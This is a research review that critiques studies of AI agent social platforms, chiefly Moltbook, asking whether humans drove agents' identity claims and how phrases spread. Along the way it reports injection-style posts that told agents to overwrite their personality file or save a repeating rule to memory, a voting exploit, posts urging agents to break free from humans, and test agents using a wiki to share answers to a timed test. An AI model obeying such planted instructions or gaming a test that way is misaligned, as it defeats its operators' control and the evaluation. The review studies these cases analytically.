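Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall (54.8 per cent in the final dataset). But every agent needed its operator to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the operator was attentive, not who wrote the posts. Elsewhere, Li writes that the agents with regular timing resumed first. The dates are also uncertain, because Li describes a 44-hour shutdown but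 gives start and end times 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from 2 February, when the platform was supposedly offline.

Other checks gave less support as the data grew. In a version dated 7 February, Li reported that irregular accounts more often had owners with no followers on X and more often posted promotional text, and treated this as validation. In the larger dataset, neither measure was clearly related to timing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses a broader set of signs, including whether an account goes quiet at night and how much its posts vary in length. These may identify automation better, but an automated account can still be doing what its operator told it to do. An operator can write "post about the rights of agents" in the instructions once, and a scheduler can then run the agent at regular intervals.

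There is better evidence that people were involved in some of the viral stories. As Li recounts, the exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. This is good reason to distrust screenshots, but the timing data don't establish that people were responsible for most of what agents wrote on these subjects.

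### Shared habits and shared owners

Language models seem to write often about consciousness and survival. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write prompts that would make ideas, including whale conservation and the supremacy of a country, spread from agent to agent. Consciousness or persistence featured in 96 per cent of the prompts, and in 53 per cent after the researchers removed wording from their request that might have encouraged those themes. The wider set of themes, which included resonance and science-fiction "nodes", also appeared with other models, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception. This is only indirect evidence about Moltbook, because writing a prompt that must spread is a different task from posting on a forum.

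Agents may also have the same default instructions, whichever model they run on. OpenClaw's default personality file, as quoted in *Autoreflection*, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents start a discussion about "AI/agent life". Two agents with different models and unconnected operators could both write about AI life because neither operator had changed the defaults.

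These shared causes explain why many accounts write about being an agent, but not why two of them made far more strong claims than the rest. A habit shared by every copy of a model should produce claims roughly in proportion to how much each account posts. The excess suggests a cause particular to those two accounts, such as their instructions, their notes or a person's involvement. Goyal and colleagues found a similar mixture in writing style. Most Moltbook authors write very alike, but a minority are so distinctive that a classifier could match texts to authors 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent on Reddit.

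The two accounts could also belong to the same operator. Ownership records are of limited use in checking this, because an operator can open several X accounts. The security firm Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset that follows Moltbook accounts over time, the X handle of the platform's creator is linked to 2,328 agents, but no other handle is linked to more than four.

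Coordinated timing can suggest that one person runs several accounts. Li found four accounts that wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments collected up to 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li inferred that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which counts somewhat against this. Cha and Kim did not look for such links between accounts that made strong claims.

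### Crustafarianism

Authorship is hard to settle even in a famous case like Crustafarianism, the religion among Li's six stories. In *Prophet bots*, Hyde (2026) credits it to an agent called RenBot, which took the title "The Shellbreaker" and offered a faith for "agents who refuse to die by truncation", the loss of old text from a model's context. In the origin story, an agent lived in "one brittle shell", its context window, and its identity scattered when the shell cracked. The Claw then taught it to molt, shedding what was stale and keeping what was true.

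RenBot added five tenets, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath for prophets. One tenet is "the shell is mutable", and some verses resemble engineering advice ("Praise the bug report"). In Snow and Benford's terms, the religion has a diagnosis (agents lose their memories), a remedy (molting) and a motive (a kind of survival). It has no opponent, since it includes no blame for the memory loss and no demands on humans.

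The earliest post Li found dates from 29 January, a day after the platform launched. It announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, joining involved an install command that overwrites SOUL.md, the file that holds an agent's personality. An agent that ran the command would therefore have new instructions at its next session, whether or not the scripture had persuaded it.

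The church claims 1,061 adherents on its website, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found that most of the posts came from one agent and other agents wrote fewer than ten posts about installing it. Li found the religion in 0.51 per cent of posts before the shutdown and 0.18 per cent after it. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes several clusters of religious posts, with phrases such as "infinite context" and "eternal prompt", and groups them all under Crustafarianism. One cluster refers to "robotheism", which sounds like a different creed, so religious language may have spread beyond this church.

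Li placed the first author in the most irregular class and took the absurd tone and the exact number of seats as signs of a human writer. These signs are not strong evidence, because a language model can easily write in that style. Neither Li nor Hyde reports what RenBot's operator told it to do. The operator may have dictated the scripture, suggested a lobster religion in one line or left the agent running. The evidence does support a small following around one busy account.

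### Influence from claims that people wrote

A frame can influence the agents that read it no matter who wrote it, because the words enter their context in the same form. In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues instructed one agent in a team of six to promote the protection of whales. The other five had only ordinary coding instructions, yet many of them took up the cause, and some recorded it in their notes.

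Something similar may have happened on Moltbook without anyone planning it. *Autoreflection* traces the word *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check a saying attributed to the Prophet. AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, had religious material in its setup and introduced the isnād as a way to correct errors. A much more active agent, eudaemon_0, adopted AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours and later applied the isnād to software security. Other accounts then used the word in 4,618 posts and comments, of which 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and 34 named AI-Noon. The household's choices probably led to the word being introduced on Moltbook, but other agents made it common.

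Li argues, mostly from text length, that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another. In threads started by irregular accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 in replies two levels down, while in threads started by regular accounts it fell from 67 to 38. A short reply can repeat an idea in full, so these figures don't show whether the idea's influence fades.

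If operators are behind the claims, a few accounts still wrote most of those sampled, and even fewer people may be responsible. Any effect on the agents that read the claims would also remain. But the posts would no longer be evidence that agents left to themselves come to see themselves as a group with grievances. They would be more like a publicity campaign run by outsiders in a group's name than a movement of its members. The remedy would differ too, because an operator can write new instructions after a model is retrained. If the claims instead come from a habit that every copy of the model shares, limiting accounts per person would do little to stop them.

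## How posts and phrases travel across an agent platform

A claim about agents as a group can change other agents only if they come across it. A post's reach is the number of agents that load it into their context. The post has influence only if some of those agents then write or do something they otherwise would not have, and thousands may load it without doing so. A post with few readers can still matter a great deal if one of them is a busy account, as when eudaemon_0 took up the word *isnād* from AI-Noon.

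Outsiders can't measure reach directly, because the public data don't record which agents loaded which posts. The data also include vote totals but not who voted, as *Let There Be Claws* points out. Researchers therefore use votes and comments as signs of reach, and repeated phrases as signs of influence.

### From the feed to a reader

*Form Without Function* uses 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to reconstruct how posts reach readers. At each heartbeat, an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, and one step is to read the feed. Which posts it reads depends on their order in the feed, which can rank them by a score based on votes. Every posting example in the files used the forum m/general, which received 63.4 per cent of all posts. Posts there have the largest potential audience but also the most competition, since nearly two-thirds of the forum's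 posts were automated messages for minting cryptocurrency tokens.

Over the 40 days of data, 59.6 per cent of posts on Moltbook drew no comment. On 5 February, the platform shortened the interval between agents' checks from four hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts that drew any comment then fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent, because agents produced new posts faster than they commented on them. The best predictor of a response was the author's karma, the score an account accumulates from other agents' approval. Length also mattered. Of posts with up to ten words, 16.6 per cent drew a response, compared with 84.8 per cent of those with 500 words or more.

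Even a comment doesn't prove that an agent read the post. Half of all first comments arrived within about 55 seconds. *Form Without Function* treats this speed as a sign that nobody was reading, but it also acknowledges that a language model can read and answer within seconds. Repeated comments are better evidence that agents weren't reading. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 51.2 per cent of comments in Moltbook's first nine days were exact duplicates, including one that appeared 10,637 times. The number of comments can also understate reach, because many agents may load a post without responding.

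Scores are even weaker evidence, at least for the early weeks. The highest-scoring post that Zhang and colleagues found, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 points, although their dataset had only 27,269 agents. Another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. *Form Without Function* covers the same days and the following month but reports no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, presumably because Moltbook had since corrected the counts.

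Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks averaged 309 points, compared with 51 for other posts. They count as attacks several posts that urged agents to free themselves from humans, such as "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains". Posts like these might change how agents see themselves. But four posts with implausible scores account for more than half of the attack group's points, even if every attack the researchers detected was a post rather than a comment. The average is therefore weak evidence of how many agents saw a typical post of this kind.

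### How attention is distributed

The longest record comes from the revised version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents up to 6 October. Posts with at least 100 comments make up 0.49 per cent of the total but hold about 62 per cent of the comments. Much of this is spam, because bots had flooded 0.8 per cent of posts with roughly half of all stored comments. Comments are still very unequally distributed after De Marzo and colleagues remove the flooded posts.

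Attention also fades quickly. The percentage by which a post's comments grow each half hour falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier researchers found on Twitter. On the fitted curve, a post that gains 10 per cent more comments in half an hour when it is one hour old gains only about 0.6 per cent at ten hours. By the end of its first day, the average post has 98.3 per cent of the comments and 99.4 per cent of the upvotes it will have after three days. An author who wants other agents to keep seeing a claim therefore has to repeat it, which favours accounts that post constantly.

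Agents upvote posts less readily than they comment on them. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, where upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out four explanations for this difference, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing. They also found that downvotes make up only 0.31 per cent of votes, so an agent that rejects a claim rarely shows it by voting. Vote totals therefore make it hard to tell a rejected claim from an ignored one.

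Authors with more karma and followers get more upvotes, though this is partly circular because votes produce karma. Karma is also a dubious measure of popularity. *Form Without Function* found that the account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts. Even if each had received the highest number of upvotes recorded for any post, the account would have only about 31,000 karma from them.

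De Marzo and colleagues argue from the inequality that misinformation could persist indefinitely on Moltbook and reach every agent through its hubs, the few members with enormous numbers of contacts. They draw on some models of disease, in which an infection dies out unless it is contagious enough to pass a threshold, but the threshold disappears in very large networks with such hubs. Their data don't establish that this applies to Moltbook. They measured comments per post and subscribers per forum, not which agents read which others, and a curve with a thinner tail than the model's fits the comments better. A post that loses nearly all its attention within a day can persist only if agents repeat it.

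An account called MizukiAI told agents to post about daily life with their humans in the submolt m/askmoltys, to copy the whole invitation into all their future posts, and to save the rule in their memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that seven bots posting at equal rates produced most of the resulting activity, which died down soon after they stopped. The bots gave the message reach and made it look contagious for a while. Some agents did follow the instructions, but the message travelled at most one step from its source. It would have kept spreading only if each agent that repeated it had persuaded, on average, at least one more.

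### Following phrases between forums

In *The Synthetic Social Graph* (2026), Cha and Kim looked for less deliberate repetition in 184,203 posts from two weeks in April. They searched for four-word phrases that occurred at least five times, in posts by at least three authors and in at least two submolts, and followed 50 of these "viral" phrases. They ranked the authors who used each phrase by when they first used it, so the third author has an adoption rank of 3.

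Cha and Kim were mainly interested in bridge accounts, which they defined as accounts active in at least five submolts. In human networks, people who belong to several groups often carry new ideas from one group to another. If bridge accounts did the same on Moltbook, a few of them could spread a description of agents from one forum to all the others. Cha and Kim found 458 bridge accounts, of which 325 had used at least one of the phrases. They averaged each account's adoption ranks and classed the account as early if the average was 2 or lower and late if it was 5 or higher. One account was early and 324 were late, with a mean rank of 116. Cha and Kim concluded that bridge accounts amplify phrases but don't introduce them.

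The phrase traced as an example, "i think this is", appeared first in m/general, then in m/philosophy after 1.2 hours and in m/consciousness after 4.7 hours. But this is ordinary English, and no agent needs to learn it from another. The phrase also appeared in the five listed forums in order of how often agents used it there, from 247 times in m/general to 21 in m/consciousness. Independent use would tend to produce the same order, because a common phrase turns up sooner where agents write more. The delays are shorter than steady use over two weeks would predict, though agents don't post steadily.

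The cutoffs are a separate problem that would remain even if every phrase were distinctive. If 231 accounts use a phrase in random order, their average rank is 116, and a given account has a 0.9 per cent chance (2/231) of being among the first two and a 98 per cent chance of being fifth or later. Among 325 accounts that each used one such phrase, about three would count as early by luck alone. Averaging ranks across phrases makes an early result even rarer. An account that was the first to use one phrase and the 201st to use another has an average rank of 101, so it counts as late even though it may have invented the first phrase.

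One early account in 325 is about what chance would produce, so it isn't evidence of anything particular to bridge accounts. Even that one is doubtful, because Cha and Kim also report a lowest average rank of 25.7, which would mean there were no early accounts.

A fair test would start with phrases that were rare on Moltbook before the two weeks began and that the same models seldom write when they haven't seen the platform. It would divide each rank by the number of accounts that used the phrase, so that ranks can be compared across phrases. It would then compare bridge accounts with other accounts that post equally often, since a busy account has more chances to be early. Researchers could also account for posting frequency by keeping the author, time and submolt of every post and randomly shuffling which posts in each submolt contain the phrase. Repeating this a thousand times would show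 how late bridge accounts appear when accounts don't copy each other. If bridge accounts were later in the real data than in nearly all the shuffles, that would support Cha and Kim's conclusion.

Even a distinctive phrase can appear in many places without any agent influencing another. Zhang and colleagues found the same token-minting message 2,411 times under more than 130 account names, which suggests a shared script. To distinguish copying from a shared cause, researchers need to know what each agent could see before it wrote. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) proposes a step towards this by modelling whether an agent becomes more likely to adopt a phrase as its exposure grows. But it counts any two-word sequence shared by two agents as a case of spreading, even one as ordinary as "of the".

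### What agents could see before they wrote

In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and began to leave one another answers to a timed test. The wiki's logs show what each agent wrote and what was on the page and in the list of recent edits beforehand, a record that Moltbook lacks. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 1,201 account names, most of them active for only a couple of hours.

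A page's visibility in the list of recent edits affected its chance of attracting a new author more than the number of previous authors did. Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, one that filled ten lines of the list was about eight times as likely to attract a new author as one that filled a single line. Among equally visible pages, the number of previous authors made much less difference. If Moltbook's feed works in a similar way, an account can gain reach just by posting often, even if no agent particularly likes what it writes.

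The wiki study also measured copying against what agents would have written anyway. Agents wrote either "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test, for instance. If ρ is the share of form A among the examples on the page, the chance that an agent writes A is

P(A) = μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)ρ.

Here μ<sub>A</sub> is the chance that the agent writes A when the page shows only B, and μ<sub>B</sub> is the chance that it writes B when the page shows only A. For habits such as capital letters, the two add up to 0.28 on average, so the chance of A is 72 percentage points higher when the page shows only A than when it shows only B. For names that agents coined on the wiki, the difference is 91 points, because an agent is unlikely to use a new name it hasn't seen. A method without these two terms, such as the one in the phrase study on Moltbook, counts an agent's own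 habits as copying.

The estimates are limited because the logs show only what an agent could have read, and because agents on the same page were often doing the same task, which could make their writing similar. The estimates also cover only wording, not claims about what agents deserve.

### The comparison with broadcasting

Cha and Kim suggest that Moltbook works more like television than a network of equals, in that a few stations make programmes and their affiliates pass them on. In this comparison, the stations are 136 accounts that have no public profile and wrote 57,187 posts, 31 per cent of the total, and the affiliates are the bridge accounts. The accounts with the most prestige, which Cha and Kim define as total upvotes multiplied by the number of submolts, were a different set that had written only 10 to 12 posts each.

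The 136 accounts produce a great deal, but Cha and Kim don't report how many votes or comments these accounts received, so it's unclear whether they have an audience, as a television station does. The accounts also couldn't have appeared among the prestigious ones or the bridges, because both groups include only accounts with profiles. The prestige scores are hard to interpret because the top account should score about 3,040 by the stated formula, but its published score is 104.4. The evidence that bridge accounts pass phrases on, as affiliates would, depends on the adoption ranks.

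The comparison does fit the way agents respond to one another. Of all the pairs in which one agent had commented on another's post, Cha and Kim found that only 3.8 per cent had comments in both directions. Zhang and colleagues report 4.1 per cent, *Form Without Function* 3.3 per cent and *Let There Be Claws* about 1 per cent. Cha and Kim cite 10 to 30 per cent for Reddit, though not for a matched sample. These rates depend on how long researchers watch, since a single day of Cha and Kim's data gives only 1.6 per cent. That may explain why they found less reciprocity on weekends (three days of data) than on weekdays (eleven days).

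Conversations are shallow too. In the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied, 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, and no exchange went more than four levels deep. Most communication on Moltbook therefore runs one way. Researchers have not found a stable set of influencers on the platform, though, and one-way communication doesn't imply that a few accounts reach everyone.

### How agents receive talk about being an agent

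If talk about being an AI earned an account more attention, the feed might spread that talk further. Cha and Kim compared bridge accounts that had written at least one sentence such as "I am an AI" with those that had not. Accounts with such a sentence averaged 2.27 upvotes per post, and the others averaged 8.04, but the difference reverses among the accounts that post most.

| Posts in two weeks | Accounts with a claim | Upvotes per post | Accounts without | Upvotes per post |
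|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 | 8 | 1.67 | 106 | 15.29 |
| 13–30 | 19 | 2.25 | 96 | 8.92 |
| 31–115 | 37 | 2.20 | 77 | 1.58 |
| 116–3,592 | 59 | 2.40 | 56 | 1.68 |
| All | 123 | 2.27 | 335 | 8.04 |

The overall averages compare groups that post at very different rates. Most accounts with a claim post a lot, while most accounts without one post little, and these quiet accounts receive unusually many upvotes. The difference in posting is partly a result of the definition, since one sentence is enough to qualify as having a claim. An account with a 1 per cent chance of writing such a sentence in each post has an 8 per cent chance of qualifying after eight posts and a 63 per cent chance after 100.

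Cha and Kim call the pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses once like is compared with like. But here it reverses only in the busier half of the accounts. If the accounts without a claim had the same mix of activity levels as those with one, their average would be

(8 × 15.29 + 19 × 8.92 + 37 × 1.58 + 59 × 1.68) / 123 = 3.65.

That is still higher than 2.27, but much closer to it than 8.04 is. If the accounts with a claim had the other group's mix of quiet and busy accounts, they would average 2.08, and the gap would be slightly wider. Differences in activity therefore can't explain the whole gap. Something else makes the quiet accounts without a claim popular, and there are only 27 quiet accounts with a claim to compare them with. Among the busier accounts, those with a claim get about 0.6 or 0.7 more upvotes per post than those without, but Cha and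 Kim give no margin of error.

The two groups drew almost the same number of comments, 1.59 and 1.52 per post. Strong claims also drew no extra comments in the later study. The sentences differ from strong claims, however, in that they describe what one agent is, and some are disclaimers such as "I'm only a language model, but".

Zhang and colleagues divided agents into four groups by how much of their language concerned identity. From the lowest group to the highest, the average number of partners was 18.0, 31.1, 35.4 and 22.1. The agents with the fewest partners were therefore those that used almost no identity language. This contradicts the researchers' claim, which they call the "performative identity paradox", that the agents that discuss consciousness most interact least. The heaviest users of identity language did have 38 per cent fewer partners than the group just below them.

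The rise and fall may come from how the groups were formed. One mention of "consciousness" makes up a large share of a short text, and no mention makes the share zero, so agents that write little tend to fall into the highest or lowest group. These agents also have fewer chances to meet partners. The four groups wrote similar numbers of posts, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the posts were or how many comments each group wrote. Comparing agents that wrote similar amounts of text would show whether identity language is related to the number of partners.

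## Whether agents adapt to a community or join one that already suits them

Suppose a forum has ten agents. Six regularly write about agents as a group with grievances, and four write only about software. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 (47 per cent) share a subject. During the next month, three of the software agents stop posting and three new agents join, all writing about agents' grievances. Now 36 of the 45 pairs (80 per cent) share a subject. The forum has become much more uniform, although no agent has changed what it writes about.

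The forum would look the same if nobody had left and three of the software agents had taken up the others' grievances. Sorting makes a forum uniform through arrivals and departures, while influence makes it uniform when agents change their writing because of what others write. An observer could tell which had happened by following the agents that stayed all month. With sorting, seven agents stayed, and 15 of their 21 pairs share a subject at both the start and the end of the month. With influence, all ten stayed, and the number of pairs that share a subject rises from 21 to 36.

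A few accounts can change how other agents describe themselves only if agents influence one another. Similar writing among many agents in one forum is not enough to show this influence.

### Language in 42 submolts

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, looked for both processes in an archive of 3.1 million Moltbook posts by about 179,000 agents, covering 100 days from 27 January. They chose 42 active submolts with at least 50 agents and 500 posts each, for a total of 377,018 posts. They left out m/general because its subject matter is too broad.

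A small language model converted each post into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts about similar things have similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. For each submolt and week, Li, Han and colleagues averaged this cosine over all pairs of posts:

C = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(e<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>j</sub>).

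Here n is the number of posts, e<sub>i</sub> and e<sub>j</sub> are the embeddings of posts i and j, and the sum runs over every pair. A submolt converges if C rises from week to week.

To compare the vocabularies of two submolts, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2.

P and Q are the shares of each word in the two submolts, and H is entropy, which is higher when a text uses more words and uses them more evenly. If one forum used only the word "wallet" and another only "soul", each would have an entropy of 0, but the two combined would have an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence would be 1. The divergence is 0 when two forums use the same words in the same proportions.

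The average divergence between submolts rose from 0.39 to 0.52, and 816 of the 861 pairs moved apart, 443 of them by a statistically significant amount. Similarity within submolts rose in 23 of the 42, but only 12 converged significantly after a correction for the number of tests, and eight became significantly less uniform. In random samples drawn from all 42 submolts, similarity fell slightly. Li, Han and colleagues emphasise the comparison with these samples, in which similarity rose, or fell by less, in 31 submolts.

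Among the forums where agents are most likely to discuss what they are, posts became more alike in m/existential and less alike in m/emergence and m/memory. Posts in m/consciousness, m/philosophy and m/crustafarianism showed no clear trend.

Both measures can also rise without sorting or influence. Two small samples of text from the same source differ more than two large ones, so a fall in posting would raise the divergence. Daily posting on Moltbook roughly halved after 1 March, according to *Form Without Function*. Li, Han and colleagues don't report a correction for sample size.

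The similarity measure compares posts rather than agents, so it includes pairs of posts by the same author. If one account's share of a forum's posts grows from a tenth to a half, the share of pairs in which it wrote both posts rises from 1 to 25 per cent. An agent's posts usually resemble one another, so one account could make the forum more uniform just by posting more. The members would seem to have converged even if they were the same agents, writing as they always had.

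### Arrivals, departures and votes

To separate sorting from influence, Li, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the agents that were active in at least ten of 18 weeks. (The dates they give for the archive cover only 15 calendar weeks, so the period is uncertain.) In most of the 31 submolts with enough such agents, similarity stayed level or fell. None of the submolts that had converged as a whole showed significant convergence among these long-standing agents, which correspond to the seven that stayed in the opening example.

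This is good evidence against slow adaptation, but agents might still adapt quickly. An agent that reads a forum's recent posts before it writes could match their style in its first session and never change again, so its later posts would show no trend.

Li, Han and colleagues argue instead that newcomers suit their submolts from the start. Across 21,849 cases, a newcomer's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the typical content of the submolt it appeared in, and 0.34 to that of a random other submolt. In 41 of the 42 submolts, first posts were on average more similar to the submolt they appeared in. However, the agent wrote that post for that submolt, and an agent posting in a cryptocurrency forum will probably write about cryptocurrency, whatever it would have written elsewhere.

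They checked whether agents' public profiles could explain the match, but the profiles accounted for only 5.6 per cent of the variation. First posts were also closer to the submolt's content than the profiles were. Li, Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents choose submolts based on more than their declared interests, but agents tailoring their first posts to the submolt would explain it at least as well. *Form Without Function* found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, which also makes it doubtful that declared interests guide the choice. Operators' instructions might guide it, but researchers can't see them.

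A better test would use posts that an agent wrote elsewhere before joining a submolt. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that 85.6 per cent of agents took part in only one submolt, so such posts are scarce.

The evidence on departures is thin too. Li, Han and colleagues divided 12,140 agents into two groups by how typical their posts were of their submolt. The more typical agents remained active for 3.69 weeks on average and the others for 3.40, a difference of two days. The more typical agents also posted more often, 8.1 times a week compared with 6.8. Part of this may be circular, because an account that posts a lot pulls the submolt's average towards its own writing and so looks typical. Agents also stop for reasons unrelated to the forum, since an operator can switch an agent off at any time. In *Form Without Function*, 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five posts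 or comments had stopped posting and commenting before the 40 days of data ended.

Li, Han and colleagues found the steepest rise in similarity in m/usdc, a submolt where only 2 per cent of agents arrived in the second half of the period. This is the opposite of what we would expect if well-matched newcomers were making submolts more uniform, because those with the most newcomers should then converge most. Departures, or heavier posting by the agents that remained, more likely caused the rise. The data are therefore better evidence that agents did not adapt to their communities than that they joined ones that already suited them.

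Votes might help to keep typical agents on the platform, but Li, Han and colleagues didn't test whether agents with more votes stayed longer. After adjustment for length, the author's time on the platform and other features, a post whose cosine similarity to its submolt was 0.1 higher had a score about 3 per cent higher (strictly, the score plus one). Similarity has the largest coefficient in the model, 0.28, and Li, Han and colleagues call it the strongest correlate of votes. However, this coefficient can't be compared directly with those for length or time, because it describes the effect of one unit, which for cosine similarity is almost the whole range that posts can have.

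### Responses to votes and conversations

An earlier study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), examined more directly whether individual agents change. It used 290,251 posts from Moltbook's launch to 8 February and, for each agent with at least ten posts, compared the first half of its posts with the second. The differences were modest and had no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average content as towards it.

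They then tested whether agents imitate their own successes. From ten consecutive posts by an agent they took the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. Their measure was

net progress = Δ<sub>bottom</sub> − Δ<sub>top</sub>,

where each Δ is the change in the agent's average distance from that group of posts. An agent that moves towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones has positive net progress. The values clustered around zero, and they looked much the same after Li, Li and Zhou had shuffled the scores at random.

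Agents did not seem to learn from votes, although the test would miss some learning. More than half of the posts in *Form Without Function* had no upvotes, and when most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, picking a top three and a bottom three is arbitrary. An agent also can't respond to its scores unless its program loads them.

To test the effect of conversations, Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on, and the result was similar for random posts from the same day. This test can detect an agent adopting another's whole subject, but it is poor at detecting one adopting a single claim. If one of the 20 later posts repeated the claim, and its similarity was 0.7 instead of the usual 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.025.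 The account that received the most comments in these data, eudaemon_0, helped to spread the word *isnād*, but an agent that picked up the word from it and used it once or twice would hardly have affected the result.

Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting influencers. They ranked accounts each day with PageRank, which gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts comment on it. A few accounts stood out on any given day, but the group changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen of these drew comments, but only one drew valid recommendations.

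These results don't rule out influencers emerging later. The daily number of interacting agents grew from 19 to more than 23,000 in the platform's first week, which left little time for any account to build a lasting position. After 5 February, only a third of Moltbook posts received a comment, so the response to the 45 posts was about normal, and the lack of answers is weak evidence that agents had no one in mind.

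### Drift after a popular post

Feng, Huang and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that votes have no effect. Their data cover 148,335 agents in Moltbook's first month. For 9,214 agents with substantial profiles, they measured how closely each agent's posts resembled its profile before and after its most upvoted post. Similarity fell for 71 per cent of these agents, and the average fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards lead agents to drift from their stated identities.

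Feng and colleagues did not compare these changes with what happens after an ordinary post. In another part of the study, which did not take votes into account, the similarity between agents' writing and their profiles fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over the first seven days. When they matched posts and comments with the profiles of random agents, the median similarity was 0.491, so on this measure most agents' writing had little to do with their profiles from the start. The figures for popular posts are so much lower that they are probably on a different scale, and the two declines can't be compared directly.

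Many agents begin with a post in m/introductions, which resembles a profile more than later posts do. Automated messages for minting tokens are another possible cause. They make up 57.2 per cent of the posts in the dataset, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. If an agent had its most popular post before that day and then began to mint tokens, its writing would move sharply away from its profile regardless of upvotes. Feng and colleagues don't mention removing these messages from the test.

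The same flood provides some evidence of shared norms. Feng and colleagues looked at 160 submolts that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Agents discussed the messages in 90 of them and complained in 51, including some that the messages had never reached. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". These agents treated the messages as breaking a norm, but they may not have learned that norm from one another, because language models were trained on many complaints about spam from human forums.

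### A year on Chirper.ai

The best evidence of influence comes from Chirper.ai, the older social network for AI characters. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 7 million posts that 32,000 of its agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents had a backstory written by a human, and the platform kept a record of each agent's past actions that the agent could use.

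Hashemi and Macy found signs of both sorting and influence. Agents were on average 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to other accounts. The researchers treat this as similarity at the time of the follow, but their formula doesn't exclude later posts, so some of the similarity may have developed after the follow.

Once connected, agents became about six times as similar over a year, and their posts resembled their own backstories less and less. Similarity also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. The sixfold rise partly reflects a low starting value, which must have been below 0.17 because a cosine can't exceed 1. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive and say experiments are needed to establish causes. A comparison with unconnected agents would have helped, because all agents on the platform may have become more alike, for instance after a change in the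 underlying models around July 2023.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, estimated sorting and influence on Chirper.ai separately. A language model scored each agent's weekly posts from 0 for strongly masculine language to 100 for strongly feminine language. The researchers then modelled the change in an agent's score from one week to the next:

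ΔX<sub>t</sub> = φX<sub>t−1</sub> + γN<sub>t−1</sub> + α + τ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>.

X is the agent's own score, and N is the average score of the accounts it follows. The term α accounts for the agent's usual way of writing, τ for anything that affects all agents in the same week, and ε for chance. If γ is positive, agents move towards the accounts they follow.

In the first eight weeks, agents preferred to follow accounts with similar scores. A difference of one standard deviation reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5 per cent. This preference then disappeared and for a time reversed. There was no clear sign of influence at first, but there was a modest but significant effect in weeks 33 to 48. Because the model controls for platform-wide changes, this later effect is better evidence of influence than the sixfold growth in similarity. However, the evidence concerns style and subject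 matter, and an agent can write more about feelings or sport without changing its view of what agents deserve.

Hashemi and Macy also traced two hashtags that come closer to identity claims. #AIRights reached 1,833 accounts, while #KillAllHumans reached 91. The first account to use #AIRights had 71 followers, well above the average of about 38, and the first to use #KillAllHumans had nine. They suggest that a well-connected first user helped #AIRights spread. Two cases can't establish this, especially since developers train models to avoid calls for violence but not talk of rights. The data also begin in the month #AIRights first appears, so an earlier account may have introduced it.

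### How far the findings conflict

| Study | Platform and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | Moltbook, up to 18 weeks | Long-standing agents with one another | No general growth in similarity |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Moltbook, first 12 days | Agents' posts before and after votes or comments | No measurable response |
| Feng and colleagues | Moltbook, first month | Posts with the author's profile, before and after a popular post | Less similar afterwards |
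| Hashemi and Macy | Chirper.ai, one year | Connected agents with one another | More similar over time |
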